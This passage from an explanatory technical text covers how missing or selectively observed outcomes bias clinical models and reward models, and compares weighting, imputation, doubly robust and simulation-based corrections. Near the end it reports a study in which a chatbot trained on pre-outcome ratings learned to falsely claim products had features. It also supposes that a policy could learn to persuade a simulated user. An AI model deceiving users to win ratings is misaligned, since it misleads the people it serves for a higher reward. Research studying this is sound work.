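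These gaps are far smaller than the gap between 50% and 20%, but a small difference matters more when a test is uncommon. The matched rates for blood cultures in Boston were 10.3% and 9.5%. If infections were equally common in both groups and doctors tested at random, the records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. The study can't show whether the matched patients were equally ill, or which group's testing rate was closer to the right one.

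The definition of a disease can also depend on doctors' decisions. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analyzes 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals, using a US government definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The definition requires both organ dysfunction and a sign that clinicians suspected infection, such as an order for a blood culture or an antibiotic. A patient therefore can't count as a case if nobody suspected an infection.

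A model trained on labels like these may learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites Kamran and colleagues' 2024 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.87 over all predictions and 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluids, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. A hospital that looked only at the 0.87 would overestimate how much warning the model provides.

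### Two ways to correct for unequal testing

A developer could train only on patients who had the test. In the two-group example, this gives the right answer of 10% for both groups, but only because doctors tested at random. In practice, doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so the tested patients can be a small and unusual sample.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, instead fill in the missing results with a version of the EM algorithm, the method used earlier for purchases that hadn't arrived yet. They first train a disease model on the tested patients. They also train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test from their features and their group. Two steps then alternate. The first gives each untested patient a provisional label q, which is the disease model's current prediction. The second refits the disease model to all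 patients, minimizing this quantity for each untested one:

L(q, p) − q × log(1 − p × t)

Here p is the new prediction, t is the estimated chance of a test, and L is the usual penalty for predictions that differ from the label. The second term lowers p, more strongly when t is high. This counteracts ordinary training's tendency to give higher scores to the people doctors test most. When t is 0, the term has no effect, so the method learns nothing from it about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

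Chang and Wiens first tried the correction on simulated patients. In their main comparison, doctors tested a quarter of all patients and tested the healthier group twice as often, even though it had half the rate of disease. The correction achieved a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients had a higher median AUC, 0.815, but its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the correction. The correction also had the smallest median gap between the groups, although the next best method was close (0.030 against 0.034). Training only on tested patients was good enough when testing rates were high, but every method left large gaps when they were low.

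The researchers then used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. Because so few results were missing, they could treat the recorded sepsis labels as correct, hide some of them with simulated testing rules, and compare the predictions with the hidden labels. The correction's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. The correction therefore recovered most of the benefit of having the hidden labels, but even the model with every label was a weak predictor. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than the correction did, though one of these ranked patients worse than chance.

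The method assumes that the recorded features contain everything that affects both testing and disease, and the simulated testing rules used recorded features. With enough data, training only on tested patients would then also give the right answer, but the correction holds up better when data are limited. Neither method accounts for a doctor who orders a test because the patient looks ill in a way nobody writes down.

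Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for this. In their model, each patient has a risk score r that combines recorded features x with a hidden factor z, such as how much pain the patient is in:

r = x·β + z

chance of disease = σ(r)

chance of a test = σ(α × r + x·δ)

The function σ turns a score into a probability. The number α measures how closely testing follows risk, and δ captures other influences on testing, such as screening policies or poor access to care. Many different values of these numbers can fit the same data, because the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy. The researchers therefore add two constraints. The first fixes the overall disease rate at a figure from public health statistics. The second is an assumption that some features affect testing only through risk. For example,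 height shouldn't affect whether people with the same risk get a cancer test.

They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of these were diagnosed with breast cancer. The tested women therefore contribute about 1.5 percentage points to the overall cancer rate. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which leaves about 0.5 points for the untested half, or an average risk of roughly 1%.

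Without the constraint on the overall rate, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts the medical evidence. Routine screening in Britain starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. The constraint prevented the model from assigning the same high risk to younger women who weren't tested.

Predictions for untested women are hard to check, but some of these women came back for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. For tested women, the figures were 6.0% and 1.8%. The hidden factor, z, also seems to have captured something real. Family history, which the researchers had withheld from the model, was about twice as common among women with the highest estimates of z as among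 those with the lowest. These results are encouraging, though the women who returned may differ from those who didn't.

The method depends heavily on the outside figure. If the true overall rate were 2.5% instead of the published 2%, the risk among untested women, the group the model was supposed to help with, would be about 2%, twice the estimate of 1%.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

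Testing determines whether anyone sees an outcome, but treatment can stop it from happening. Suppose half of a high-risk group would have a heart attack without extra care. A model trained on their records predicts 50% and alerts doctors, whose treatment halves the rate. The new records show heart attacks in 25% of the group, so a model retrained on them predicts 25%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, the alerts stop and the rate goes back up to 50%. The next retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats.

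Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) study this cycle mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Let ρ be the current score for a certain kind of patient and h(ρ) the rate of events once doctors have responded to that score. Retraining replaces ρ with h(ρ). Because doctors do more for patients with higher scores, h falls as ρ rises. If h falls steeply, the score can eventually alternate between two values forever, as in the example.

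If doctors respond more gradually, the score settles, but at a misleading value. Suppose treatment removes a share of the risk equal to the score, so that h(ρ) = 0.5 × (1 − ρ). Successive versions of the model then predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.3%, approaching 33%. A third of these patients do have a heart attack, so the final score looks accurate. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 50%.

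In another of the paper's examples, a drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. Doctors see the high risk scores and take patients off the drug. If the developer retrains the model on the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

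Some predictions make themselves come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to it.

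The following numbers are invented, with equally many patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors | All patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival under the model's rule | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Patients die because of the rule, but the model's AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. Retraining makes this worse, since the new model will predict even worse outcomes for fast-growing tumors. Unlike the error in the heart attack predictions, this one doesn't reverse, because each round of data supports the decision that caused the harm.

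AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. In the heart attack example, treatment brings the high-risk group's risk closer to everyone else's, so the model separates the groups less well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a rise or fall in AUC indicates harm depends on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and on whether everyone or no one got the treatment before the model was used. They prove this only for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, but that is enough to rule out AUC as a general measure of whether a model helps.

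They have a similar result for calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then half of the patients it gives a 50% risk of a heart attack, for instance, will have one. If it is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the event rate hasn't changed for any kind of patient, so acting on the model made no difference to outcomes. For example, if predictions of 50% are still correct after a year of alerts, the alerts aren't preventing heart attacks.

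### What happens when developers update clinical models

Liley and colleagues' results are theorems, so they don't show how often retraining goes wrong in hospitals. Studies of real updates test this problem less directly. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested a version retrained only on veterans involved with the legal system. The share of flagged patients who later attempted or died by suicide rose from 11.7% to 12.4%, and the share of cases the model missed fell from 55.1% to 52.7%, but neither change was statistically significant. The study didn't examine whether care had prevented some of the suicides that the original model predicted. If care did prevent some, those patients would count as false alarms in the data, and retraining would teach the model to stop flagging people like them.

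Other harm from updates is better documented. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines models that gain access to laboratory results, which only some patients have. One experiment compared a version of a model with the laboratory data to one retrained without it, each flagging the 20% of hospital visits it scored highest. Among patients who were later admitted but had no laboratory results, the version with the data caught 72% to 80% fewer in each of five racial groups. For those with Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the share caught fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. The version with the data caught more of the admitted patients who did have results.

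This can happen even if the updated model misjudges no one, because the number of alerts is limited. When the researchers froze the original model and added a term for laboratory results, patients without results kept their order relative to each other, but others moved past them, and the model caught only 7.3% of those later admitted. Changes to the model narrowed the gap, and a change to how the hospital draws up the list of alerts closed it. If alerts lead to more tests, the problem could grow over time, because patients without results would get fewer alerts, then fewer tests, and then fewer labels in the next round of training.

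### Where the missing labels can come from

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that in observational data, a difference between groups caused by biased labels can look just like a real difference, and that telling them apart may require a planned experiment.

The simplest experiment is to make a few decisions at random. In Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial, clinicians tested only about one in twenty of the adults they considered at risk of diabetes. Testing a random 200 of the others would give an estimate of how many cases the clinicians were missing. If 10% of those tested had diabetes, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A blood test carries little risk, so the drawbacks are mainly the expense and staff time.

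Developers can build random testing into a policy because it already gives each action a probability. For example, they could make sure that it gives every patient at least a 5% chance of a certain test. They then know exactly how likely each outcome was to be observed, even if the policy uses information that humans can't easily interpret. The main drawback is noise. A tested patient who had a 5% chance of being tested counts as 20 patients, and if only 1% of patients have the disease, 1,000 random tests will find about 10 cases.

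Random decisions are much harder to justify when they could hurt someone. No court would release defendants at random if judges thought them dangerous. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem with hold-out sets, one of the remedies that Liley and colleagues discuss. A hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's score, so their outcomes show what happens under ordinary care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that developers need recent data of this kind to update a model safely. But if the scores help patients, those in the hold-out set go without that help so that later patients can have a better model.

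In the heart attack example, 100 high-risk patients without alerts would have about 50 heart attacks instead of 25. The standard error on that 50% risk would be 5 points, small enough to show that the retrained model's 25% is wrong. A hold-out set of 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points but lead to about 250 extra heart attacks instead of 25. Even 25 extra heart attacks would be hard to defend if a trial had already shown that the treatment works. In that case, the developer can often use the trial result instead of a hold-out set. If treatment halved the risk in the trial, a rate of 25% among treated patients implies about 50% without treatment. This calculation requires records of who got the treatment, and it fails if the treatment works differently in these patients than it did in the trial.

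Random decisions are most acceptable when doctors are unsure what to do, for example with patients close to the threshold for treatment. But randomizing only those decisions provides labels only for those patients, so the model could still be wrong about people far from the threshold.

Using natural variation between decision-makers avoids the ethical problem because nobody's care changes for the sake of the data. It requires enough decision-makers who differ substantially but see similar cases, and doctors may not see similar cases because many hospitals don't assign patients at random. It also fails if the decision-makers differ in other ways that affect outcomes. For example, a doctor who orders more tests may also prescribe more drugs, so their patients' outcomes reflect both habits. The method also provides no data on what tests would show in patients whom every doctor would leave untested.

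Changes in a hospital's rules can create similar variation. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing such patients before and after the change gives an estimate of the effect of recommending treatment, provided that clinicians can't adjust the inputs to move a patient above the threshold. This effect will be smaller than that of the treatment itself if some doctors ignore the recommendation.

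Expert agreement can help with cases that never get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) notes that some defendants are legally ineligible for bail, so methods that assume everyone has some chance of release don't apply to them. The paper proposes learning from the experts' decisions instead. For instance, if nearly all doctors would decide against testing a certain kind of patient, the developer labels those patients as healthy. This takes almost no extra work, and in simulations reported in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021), it did best in every case except the one where it was known to fail.

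Experts can agree and still be wrong, however. Chang and Wiens cite evidence that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. If most doctors share this habit, a method that relies on their agreement would confidently label missed cases "healthy". Testing a small random sample of the patients doctors agree not to test can guard against this. If all 300 patients in such a sample are healthy, the rate of disease in the whole group is probably below 1%.

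Outside data on disease prevalence are also cheap and don't require anyone to change a decision, but a single overall rate doesn't show who the missing cases are. In the two-group example, the recorded rates are 5% and 2%. If the developer knows that 10% of all patients have the disease but doesn't know how doctors chose whom to test, the true rates could be 10% in both groups, or about 14% in one and 6% in the other. Separate rates for each group would settle this, if they exist. Published rates that count only diagnosed people have the same flaw as the developer's own records, because they miss cases among people whom no doctor tested.

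## Correcting for who answers with recorded information

The developer doesn't control which of the health assistant's patients reply to the follow-up message, but it usually has records on those who don't reply, such as their age, their complaint and the advice they got. If patients with the same records are equally likely to reply whether or not they recovered, the outcomes are missing at random, and the developer can use those records to correct for the missing replies.

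Suppose the assistant advises 1,000 patients, half with a new complaint and half with a long-standing one. Patients with new complaints recover more often and reply more often, but within each group recovery has no effect on replying.

| | New complaint | Long-standing complaint | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Patients who recover | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Patients who reply | 40% | 10% | 25% |
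| Replies | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Replies that report recovery | 160 | 20 | 180 |

The replies show a recovery rate of 72% (180 of 250), while the true rate is 60%. The error arises because patients with new complaints make up half of all patients but 80% of those who reply.

### Weighting the replies

To use inverse probability weighting, the developer first trains a model to predict who replies. The developer can train it on all 1,000 patients, since it's known whether each one replied. Here the model only has to estimate the two reply rates, 0.4 and 0.1.

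The developer then counts each reply as one divided by its observation probability. A reply from someone with a new complaint counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, and a reply from someone with a long-standing one counts 10 times. The weighted recoveries come to 160 × 2.5 + 20 × 10 = 600, out of a weighted total of 1,000, which is the true rate of 60%. (The weights for unfinished software fixes worked the same way, with the chance of staying under observation in place of the chance of replying.)

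In general, let e be the probability of observing the outcome in situation x after action a. If silent cases count as 0, the average of O × R / e over many such cases is

E[O × R / e | x, a] = e × E[R | x, a, O = 1] / e = E[R | x, a, O = 1]

This is the average among recorded cases of that kind. If outcomes are missing at random, it equals E[R | x, a], the average among all cases of that kind. So weighting restores each kind of case to its proper share of the total. It doesn't correct for differences between repliers and non-repliers of the same kind, because we assume there are none.

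The developer then checks the weights by comparing the weighted replies with the full list of patients. In the example, long-standing complaints make up 20% of the raw replies and 50% of the weighted ones, which matches their share among all patients. If the weighted replies still came from patients who were, on average, ten years younger than the full list, the developer would add age to the reply model and recompute the weights. This check can only reveal imbalances in recorded information.

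Dividing the weighted recoveries by the total weight, instead of by the number of patients, also helps. Suppose 60 patients with long-standing complaints happen to reply instead of 50, and 24 of them have recovered. With the same weights as before, the weighted recoveries come to 640. That is 64% of the 1,000 patients but 58% of the total weight, which is now 1,100. Dividing by the total weight also keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%.

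Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted replies have a large influence. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted replies that would be about as informative:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 50 × 10²) = 160, so the developer's 250 replies give about as much precision as 160 replies from patients drawn at random. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 250 patients drawn at random.

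In training, the developer multiplies each recorded case's term in the loss, or its REINFORCE update, by the weight. Evaluating a new policy on old data requires a further factor. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the version for recommendations, which divides the new policy's probability of recommending an item by the probability that the old system showed it. If outcomes can also go missing, the weight becomes

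π_new(a | x) / (π_old(a | x) × e)

The weight on each reply can be large because its denominator is the product of two small probabilities. If the old policy gave an answer 10% of the time, the new one always gives it, and 10% of users reply, each reply counts 100 times.

### When a group almost never replies

If patients with long-standing complaints never replied, positivity would fail. The developer would have no replies from them to weight, so the estimate would be 80%, the rate for the other group.

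A very low reply rate meets the condition but is nearly as bad as failing it. If 1% of patients with long-standing complaints reply, the developer gets about five replies from them, and each counts 100 times. The effective sample size falls to about 20, and the standard error rises to 11 points.

Mistakes in the reply model also do the most damage when the probabilities are small. If the model's estimate of the higher reply rate is 38% instead of 40%, the weighted estimate is 60.5%. If its estimate of the lower rate is 8% instead of 10%, also a two-point mistake, the weighted estimate is 57.8%. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that weighting depends heavily on accurate probabilities and that finding suitable ones is still a major challenge. Recommender researchers often just assume that the probability is a fixed function of an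 item's popularity.

A common remedy for extreme weights is to cap them, which reduces noise but adds bias. With the original reply rates, a cap of 5 halves the weight of replies about long-standing complaints. The effective sample size rises from 160 to 225, but the estimate becomes 500/750, or 66.7%, which brings back more than half of the original 12-point error. That added bias outweighs the drop in standard error from 3.7 points to 3.0.

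With a 1% reply rate, a cap of 50 reduces the typical total error slightly, from 11 points to 10. It again halves the weights and produces a bias of 6.7 points, but it lowers the standard error from 11 points to 7.5. Capping is worth considering when a handful of cases dominates the estimate, and the developer should report how the estimate changes with the cap. For training, the greater danger is a cap that affects some responses more than others, because the remaining bias then changes their ranking.

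### Predicting the missing outcomes

Imputation is an alternative to weighting the replies. The developer trains a model m(x, a) on only the patients who replied, to predict recovery from the recorded information, then averages its predictions over all 1,000 patients. If outcomes are missing at random, patients who replied are typical of others with the same records, so the model can learn the right rates from them. In the example, it predicts 80% for one group and 40% for the other, and the average is again 60%.

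Weighting requires a good model of who replies, while imputation requires one of who recovers. If the developer left the type of complaint out of the outcome model, it would predict a 72% chance of recovery for everyone, and the resulting average would be as wrong as the average of the raw replies.

Imputation also hides violations of positivity. When a group never replies, the balance check after weighting shows that the group is missing, but a prediction model still produces a number for it by extrapolating from people who may be quite different. Imputed outcomes can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If the developer treats the 750 predictions as real replies, the standard error appears to be 1.5 points when it is really 3.7.

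Training a reward model on recorded outcomes and then using it to score every response is a form of imputation. If the model's inputs include everything that affects whether a patient replies, and it is flexible enough to fit how outcomes actually depend on those inputs, it doesn't need weights. Weights matter when the model can't fit everything. For example, a model that could only give one number for all patients would learn 72% from the raw replies and 60% from the weighted ones. Large language models are much more flexible than this, so weighting a reward model's training data may well help less than the theory seems to imply.

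### Combining weights with predictions

The doubly robust estimator uses both models. It has the same form as the core of Takehi and colleagues' HyPeR, a prediction plus a weighted correction for its error:

m + (O / ê) × (R − m)

Here ê is the modeled observation probability.

To see when this works, let p be the true recovery rate for some kind of patient and e the true observation probability. On average, the correction term equals (e / ê) × (p − m), so the average value is m + (e / ê) × (p − m). Subtracting p gives

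error = (m − p) × (1 − e / ê)

The error is a product, so it is zero if either the outcome model is right (m = p) or the observation model is right (ê = e). If both are slightly wrong, the error is small because it is the product of two small numbers.

In the example, the estimator gives these results:

| Predicted recovery rate (new, long-standing) | Modeled reply rate (new, long-standing) | Estimate |
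|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 72%, 72% | Right: 40%, 10% | 60% |
| Right: 80%, 40% | Wrong: 25%, 25% | 60% |
| Wrong: 72%, 72% | Wrong: 25%, 25% | 72% |
| Wrong: 72%, 72% | Wrong: 10%, 40% | 84% |

If neither model accounts for the type of complaint, the estimate is 72%, the same as from the raw replies. If the reply model has the two groups' reply rates swapped, the estimate is 84%, further from the truth than with no correction. That estimate also implies that 104% of patients with new complaints recover, an impossible figure that should alert the developer to a problem. In practice, the two models are quite likely to share a weakness, since the same team usually builds them from the same records.

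The guarantee also depends on outcomes being missing at random, which they aren't in the original advice example. The records contain nothing that distinguishes patients who recovered from those who didn't, so the best reply model gives everyone on style A the same 26% probability of replying, and the best outcome model gives them the same prediction, 53.8%. Weighting, imputation and the doubly robust estimator therefore produce the same results as dropping the patients who didn't reply, and still rank the worse style first.

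### Tests in which the answer was known

Researchers can measure how well weighting works by hiding known outcomes. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations of chatbot feedback, how well it worked depended heavily on whether the missing-at-random assumption held. They took replies that GPT-4 had already scored, treated its scores as the truth, and simulated which users would leave feedback. When feedback rates differed only between topics, the raw average was off by 2.5 points, and weighting by topic reduced the error to 0.2. When dissatisfied users within a topic could also be up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw average was off by 36 points and the weighted average by 25.

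The error was larger in the hard case, even though more interactions received feedback there (about 17%, versus 7% in the easy case). The researchers also dropped about half of the interactions because those didn't fit into any topic cluster. A company that did the same would get an estimate for only part of its traffic.

A second test, which involves no simulated users, comes from research on whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers often check this only on problems the model solved correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a missing-data problem, in which a correct answer corresponds to a reply. The faithfulness rate was 50.7% across all problems and about 58% among those solved correctly. Estimating the chance of a correct answer from the number of reasoning steps,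 and weighting accordingly, lowered the second figure to 56.4%. A more flexible estimate lowered it to 55.5%.

Weighting therefore closed only 23% to 34% of the gap, probably because correct and incorrect answers differ in ways that the number of steps doesn't capture. Extreme weights didn't cause the shortfall, since the largest was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472. A developer who had only the correctly solved problems would have seen no extreme weights and a plausible result, with no sign that most of the bias remained.

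### Evidence from recommender systems and search

Recommender systems ran into this problem long before chatbots did. People mostly rate songs or films they chose themselves, and they tend to choose things they expect to like. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a 2006 study of this effect by Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel and colleagues, who worked with Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could use a five-point scale to rate whatever song was playing, and the researchers also asked participants to rate random songs. The random songs got much lower ratings, so the recorded ratings did not represent the missing ones.

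The resulting dataset became a standard test because it includes both kinds of ratings. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) reports that it contains about 300,000 ordinary ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 users, and that 5,400 of those users also rated ten randomly chosen songs each. Almost 98% of the possible ordinary ratings are missing, and 99.6% are missing for the least-rated song. If every user were equally likely to rate that song, each of its ratings would get a weight of about 230. The study chose songs at random, but its participants volunteered and all 5,400 had already rated at least ten songs, so the results are less informative about listeners who never rate anything.

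Schnabel and colleagues' *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied inverse probability weighting to data like these. Models trained with the weights predicted the randomly assigned ratings better than models trained without them. But the researchers estimated the observation probabilities for the Yahoo data from a small part of the random ratings, and most developers don't have random ratings.

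Search engines provide a larger test, with less encouraging results. People are more likely to click on a result near the top of the page, partly because they may never look further down. A user clicks on a result only if it is relevant (R = 1) and they looked at it (O = 1). The standard correction weights each click by one divided by the chance that a user looks at that position.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested such corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The full dataset covers 1.2 billion search sessions, and experts judged the relevance of nearly 400,000 results for evaluation. The dataset's creators had found that four well-known corrections did no better overall than ignoring the bias. Hager and colleagues had reason to doubt this comparison, because random ordering scored higher than every method in it. The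 creators had also taken their estimates of position bias from a software library instead of measuring it at Baidu, and over 20% of the documents were placeholders.

The new study removed the placeholders and estimated the bias from the data. One method uses documents that appeared at different positions for the same search, much as bail researchers use differences between judges. Several estimation methods showed that users strongly favored the top positions, so there was a real bias to correct. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks, but they did not consistently improve the ranking as judged by the experts. The choice of loss function and input features made a much larger difference.

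The corrections may not work well on real data. Experts and users may also want different things, in which case better click models might satisfy users without pleasing experts. The test queries were also unusual, since only about 13% appeared in the training data for the main comparison. Hager and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, but their results are a good reason not to judge a correction by how well it predicts the recorded signal. A live test of whether people found what they wanted would be more convincing.

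Corrections have done better in live advertising, as in Kuaishou's 2026 test of its correction for late purchases. That success is only weak evidence that weighting chatbot feedback will work, because late purchases eventually arrive, but nobody ever learns what rating a chatbot user who left no rating would have given.

### Reward models trained on user feedback

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses weighting to train reward models for language models on clicks, copies and upvotes. Users are more likely to give such feedback on replies they feel strongly about, so the method estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular reply and weights each training example by one divided by that probability. Feedback can also be wrong, as with a mistaken click, so the loss function accounts for the chance of a wrong label.

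*CausalRM* reports that policies trained with its reward model improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model handles harmful requests. The researchers almost certainly simulated the missing feedback by hiding some labels, because they tested the reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, public datasets that label every reply. The gains show that the method can work when feedback goes missing according to a rule the researchers chose, but real users may not follow such a rule.

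An estimate based on the full text of a reply can handle some cases that look missing not at random. If everyone dislikes rude replies and complains about them, the text alone predicts both the dislike and the complaint, so weighting by text is enough. It isn't enough if people disagree about the same reply and those who dislike it are more likely to say so.

Weighting can also do harm when silence has already been turned into a label. In their study of copied answers, Wang and colleagues, an overlapping team, hid labels in the same three datasets and compared several existing corrections. Satisfied users in the simulation were twice as likely to act as dissatisfied ones, and the log showed only positive feedback. The existing methods therefore had to count silence as a negative label. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true labels that each reward model explained:

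| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilized doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Plain weighting halved R² on HelpSteer, and the plain doubly robust method did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. A stabilized variant helped on all three. The weights adjust how much each label counts, but they can't repair a label that is wrong, and here many satisfied users had negative labels. (The team's own method, ImplicitRM, treats a silent user's satisfaction as unknown.)

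Repairing wrong labels requires knowing how often they occur. Let μ be the chance that a good outcome gets a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad outcome gets a good label. If a share p of outcomes is good, the share of good labels is

(1 − μ − ν) × p + ν

Suppose that 62% of replies are labeled good. The true share could be 62% if there are no errors, 60% if μ is 10% and ν is 20%, or 69% if μ is 10% and ν is zero. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that when these error rates vary from reply to reply, noisy labels alone generally can't determine them. They add a small set of clean labels, which a company could get from expert audits or repeated annotation. Their method searches for error rates that make the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar replies. This should work best if the replies with clean labels are typical of the rest.

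With the error rates in hand, the loss for a case with a good label becomes

[(1 − ν) × L1 − μ × L0] / (1 − μ − ν)

where L1 is the ordinary loss for a good label and L0 for a bad one. Cases with a bad label get the mirror image, with L1 and L0 exchanged and μ and ν exchanged. If μ is 10% and ν is 20%, a truly good reply gets the loss (0.8 × L1 − 0.1 × L0)/0.7 nine times out of ten and (0.9 × L0 − 0.2 × L1)/0.7 otherwise. These average out to exactly L1, the loss it should have had. Pan and colleagues prove this for any error rates that add up to less than 1, provided they are the true ones.

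Counting silence as failure fits the same formula, with ν = 0 and μ equal to the share of satisfied users who stay silent. But a correction could do little for Meta's hearts. If one satisfied user in 500 adds a heart, μ is 0.998, and the loss for each heart becomes 500 × L1 − 499 × L0. The loss would be right on average, but a few unusual users could determine the result, and a small error in μ would change it greatly.

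### Simulated users and simulated consequences

A developer can also fill in missing outcomes with a simulation, for example by asking a language model to play the patient and report whether the advice worked. This is imputation with a more elaborate model. It can supply an outcome for every case, including kinds of cases that never appear in the records.

In the main example in *RLHS*, a language model plays a shopper who needs a particular feature and has to ask a chatbot which products have it. The chatbot has the features and prices of three products. The shopper scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In the new training method, the model playing the shopper receives the result of the purchase before it rates the chatbot.

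A small model, Llama-2-7B, was trained as a chatbot on ratings given before the outcome was known. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The satisfaction of simulated shoppers reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average score was −0.71. When the model was trained with simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the average score rose to 0.18.

The researchers then tested chatbots trained both ways, built on Llama-3-8B, with 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Right after deciding, participants gave the two chatbots almost the same rating, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with simulated outcomes. After participants learned whether their purchase met their needs, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product,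 was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. This is good evidence that a simulated outcome can be more useful for training than a real rating given too early. However, outcomes are easier to simulate in shopping than in medicine, because a table can list whether a television has 8K resolution but not whether a patient will recover.

*RLHS* argues that errors in the simulator are less dangerous than errors in human expectations. The chatbot's lies can change what a shopper expects but not the simulated television. In one test, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. The average score was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the stronger simulator and well above the −0.71 without simulated outcomes.

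The argument holds for deception about a product, but the simulator's own errors can still distort training. If it underestimates how often cheap laptops break, the policy will learn to recommend cheap laptops. As with selective replies, such errors change the ranking of actions only when they differ between actions. The simulated shopper is another weak point because it does read the chatbot's claims before deciding what to buy. The policy could learn phrases that persuade the simulated shopper but not real people.

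Real outcomes can correct a simulator if the developer uses its predictions as m in the doubly robust formula. Suppose a simulator predicts recovery for 85% of patients with new complaints and 60% of patients with long-standing ones, for an average of 72.5%. Among patients who reply, the actual rates are 80% and 40%. With the right observation probabilities, the formula subtracts 5 points from the first group and 20 from the second, giving an overall estimate of 60%. But if patients with long-standing complaints never reply, the developer has to rely on the simulator's 60% for them, with no outcomes to correct it, and the overall estimate is 70%.

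## When silence depends on the outcome itself

Weighting and imputation fail in the original advice example because recovery affects who replies, even among patients with identical records. To correct for this, the developer has to make an assumption about the patients who don't reply, and usually needs further measurements too.

### Different explanations for the same records

Users copy a chatbot's answer only if they are satisfied with it and inclined to copy it, so a copy rate of 30% for a certain kind of question has more than one explanation. Perhaps 60% of users are satisfied and half of them copy the answer, or perhaps only 30% are satisfied and all of them copy it. More conversations wouldn't show which is right.

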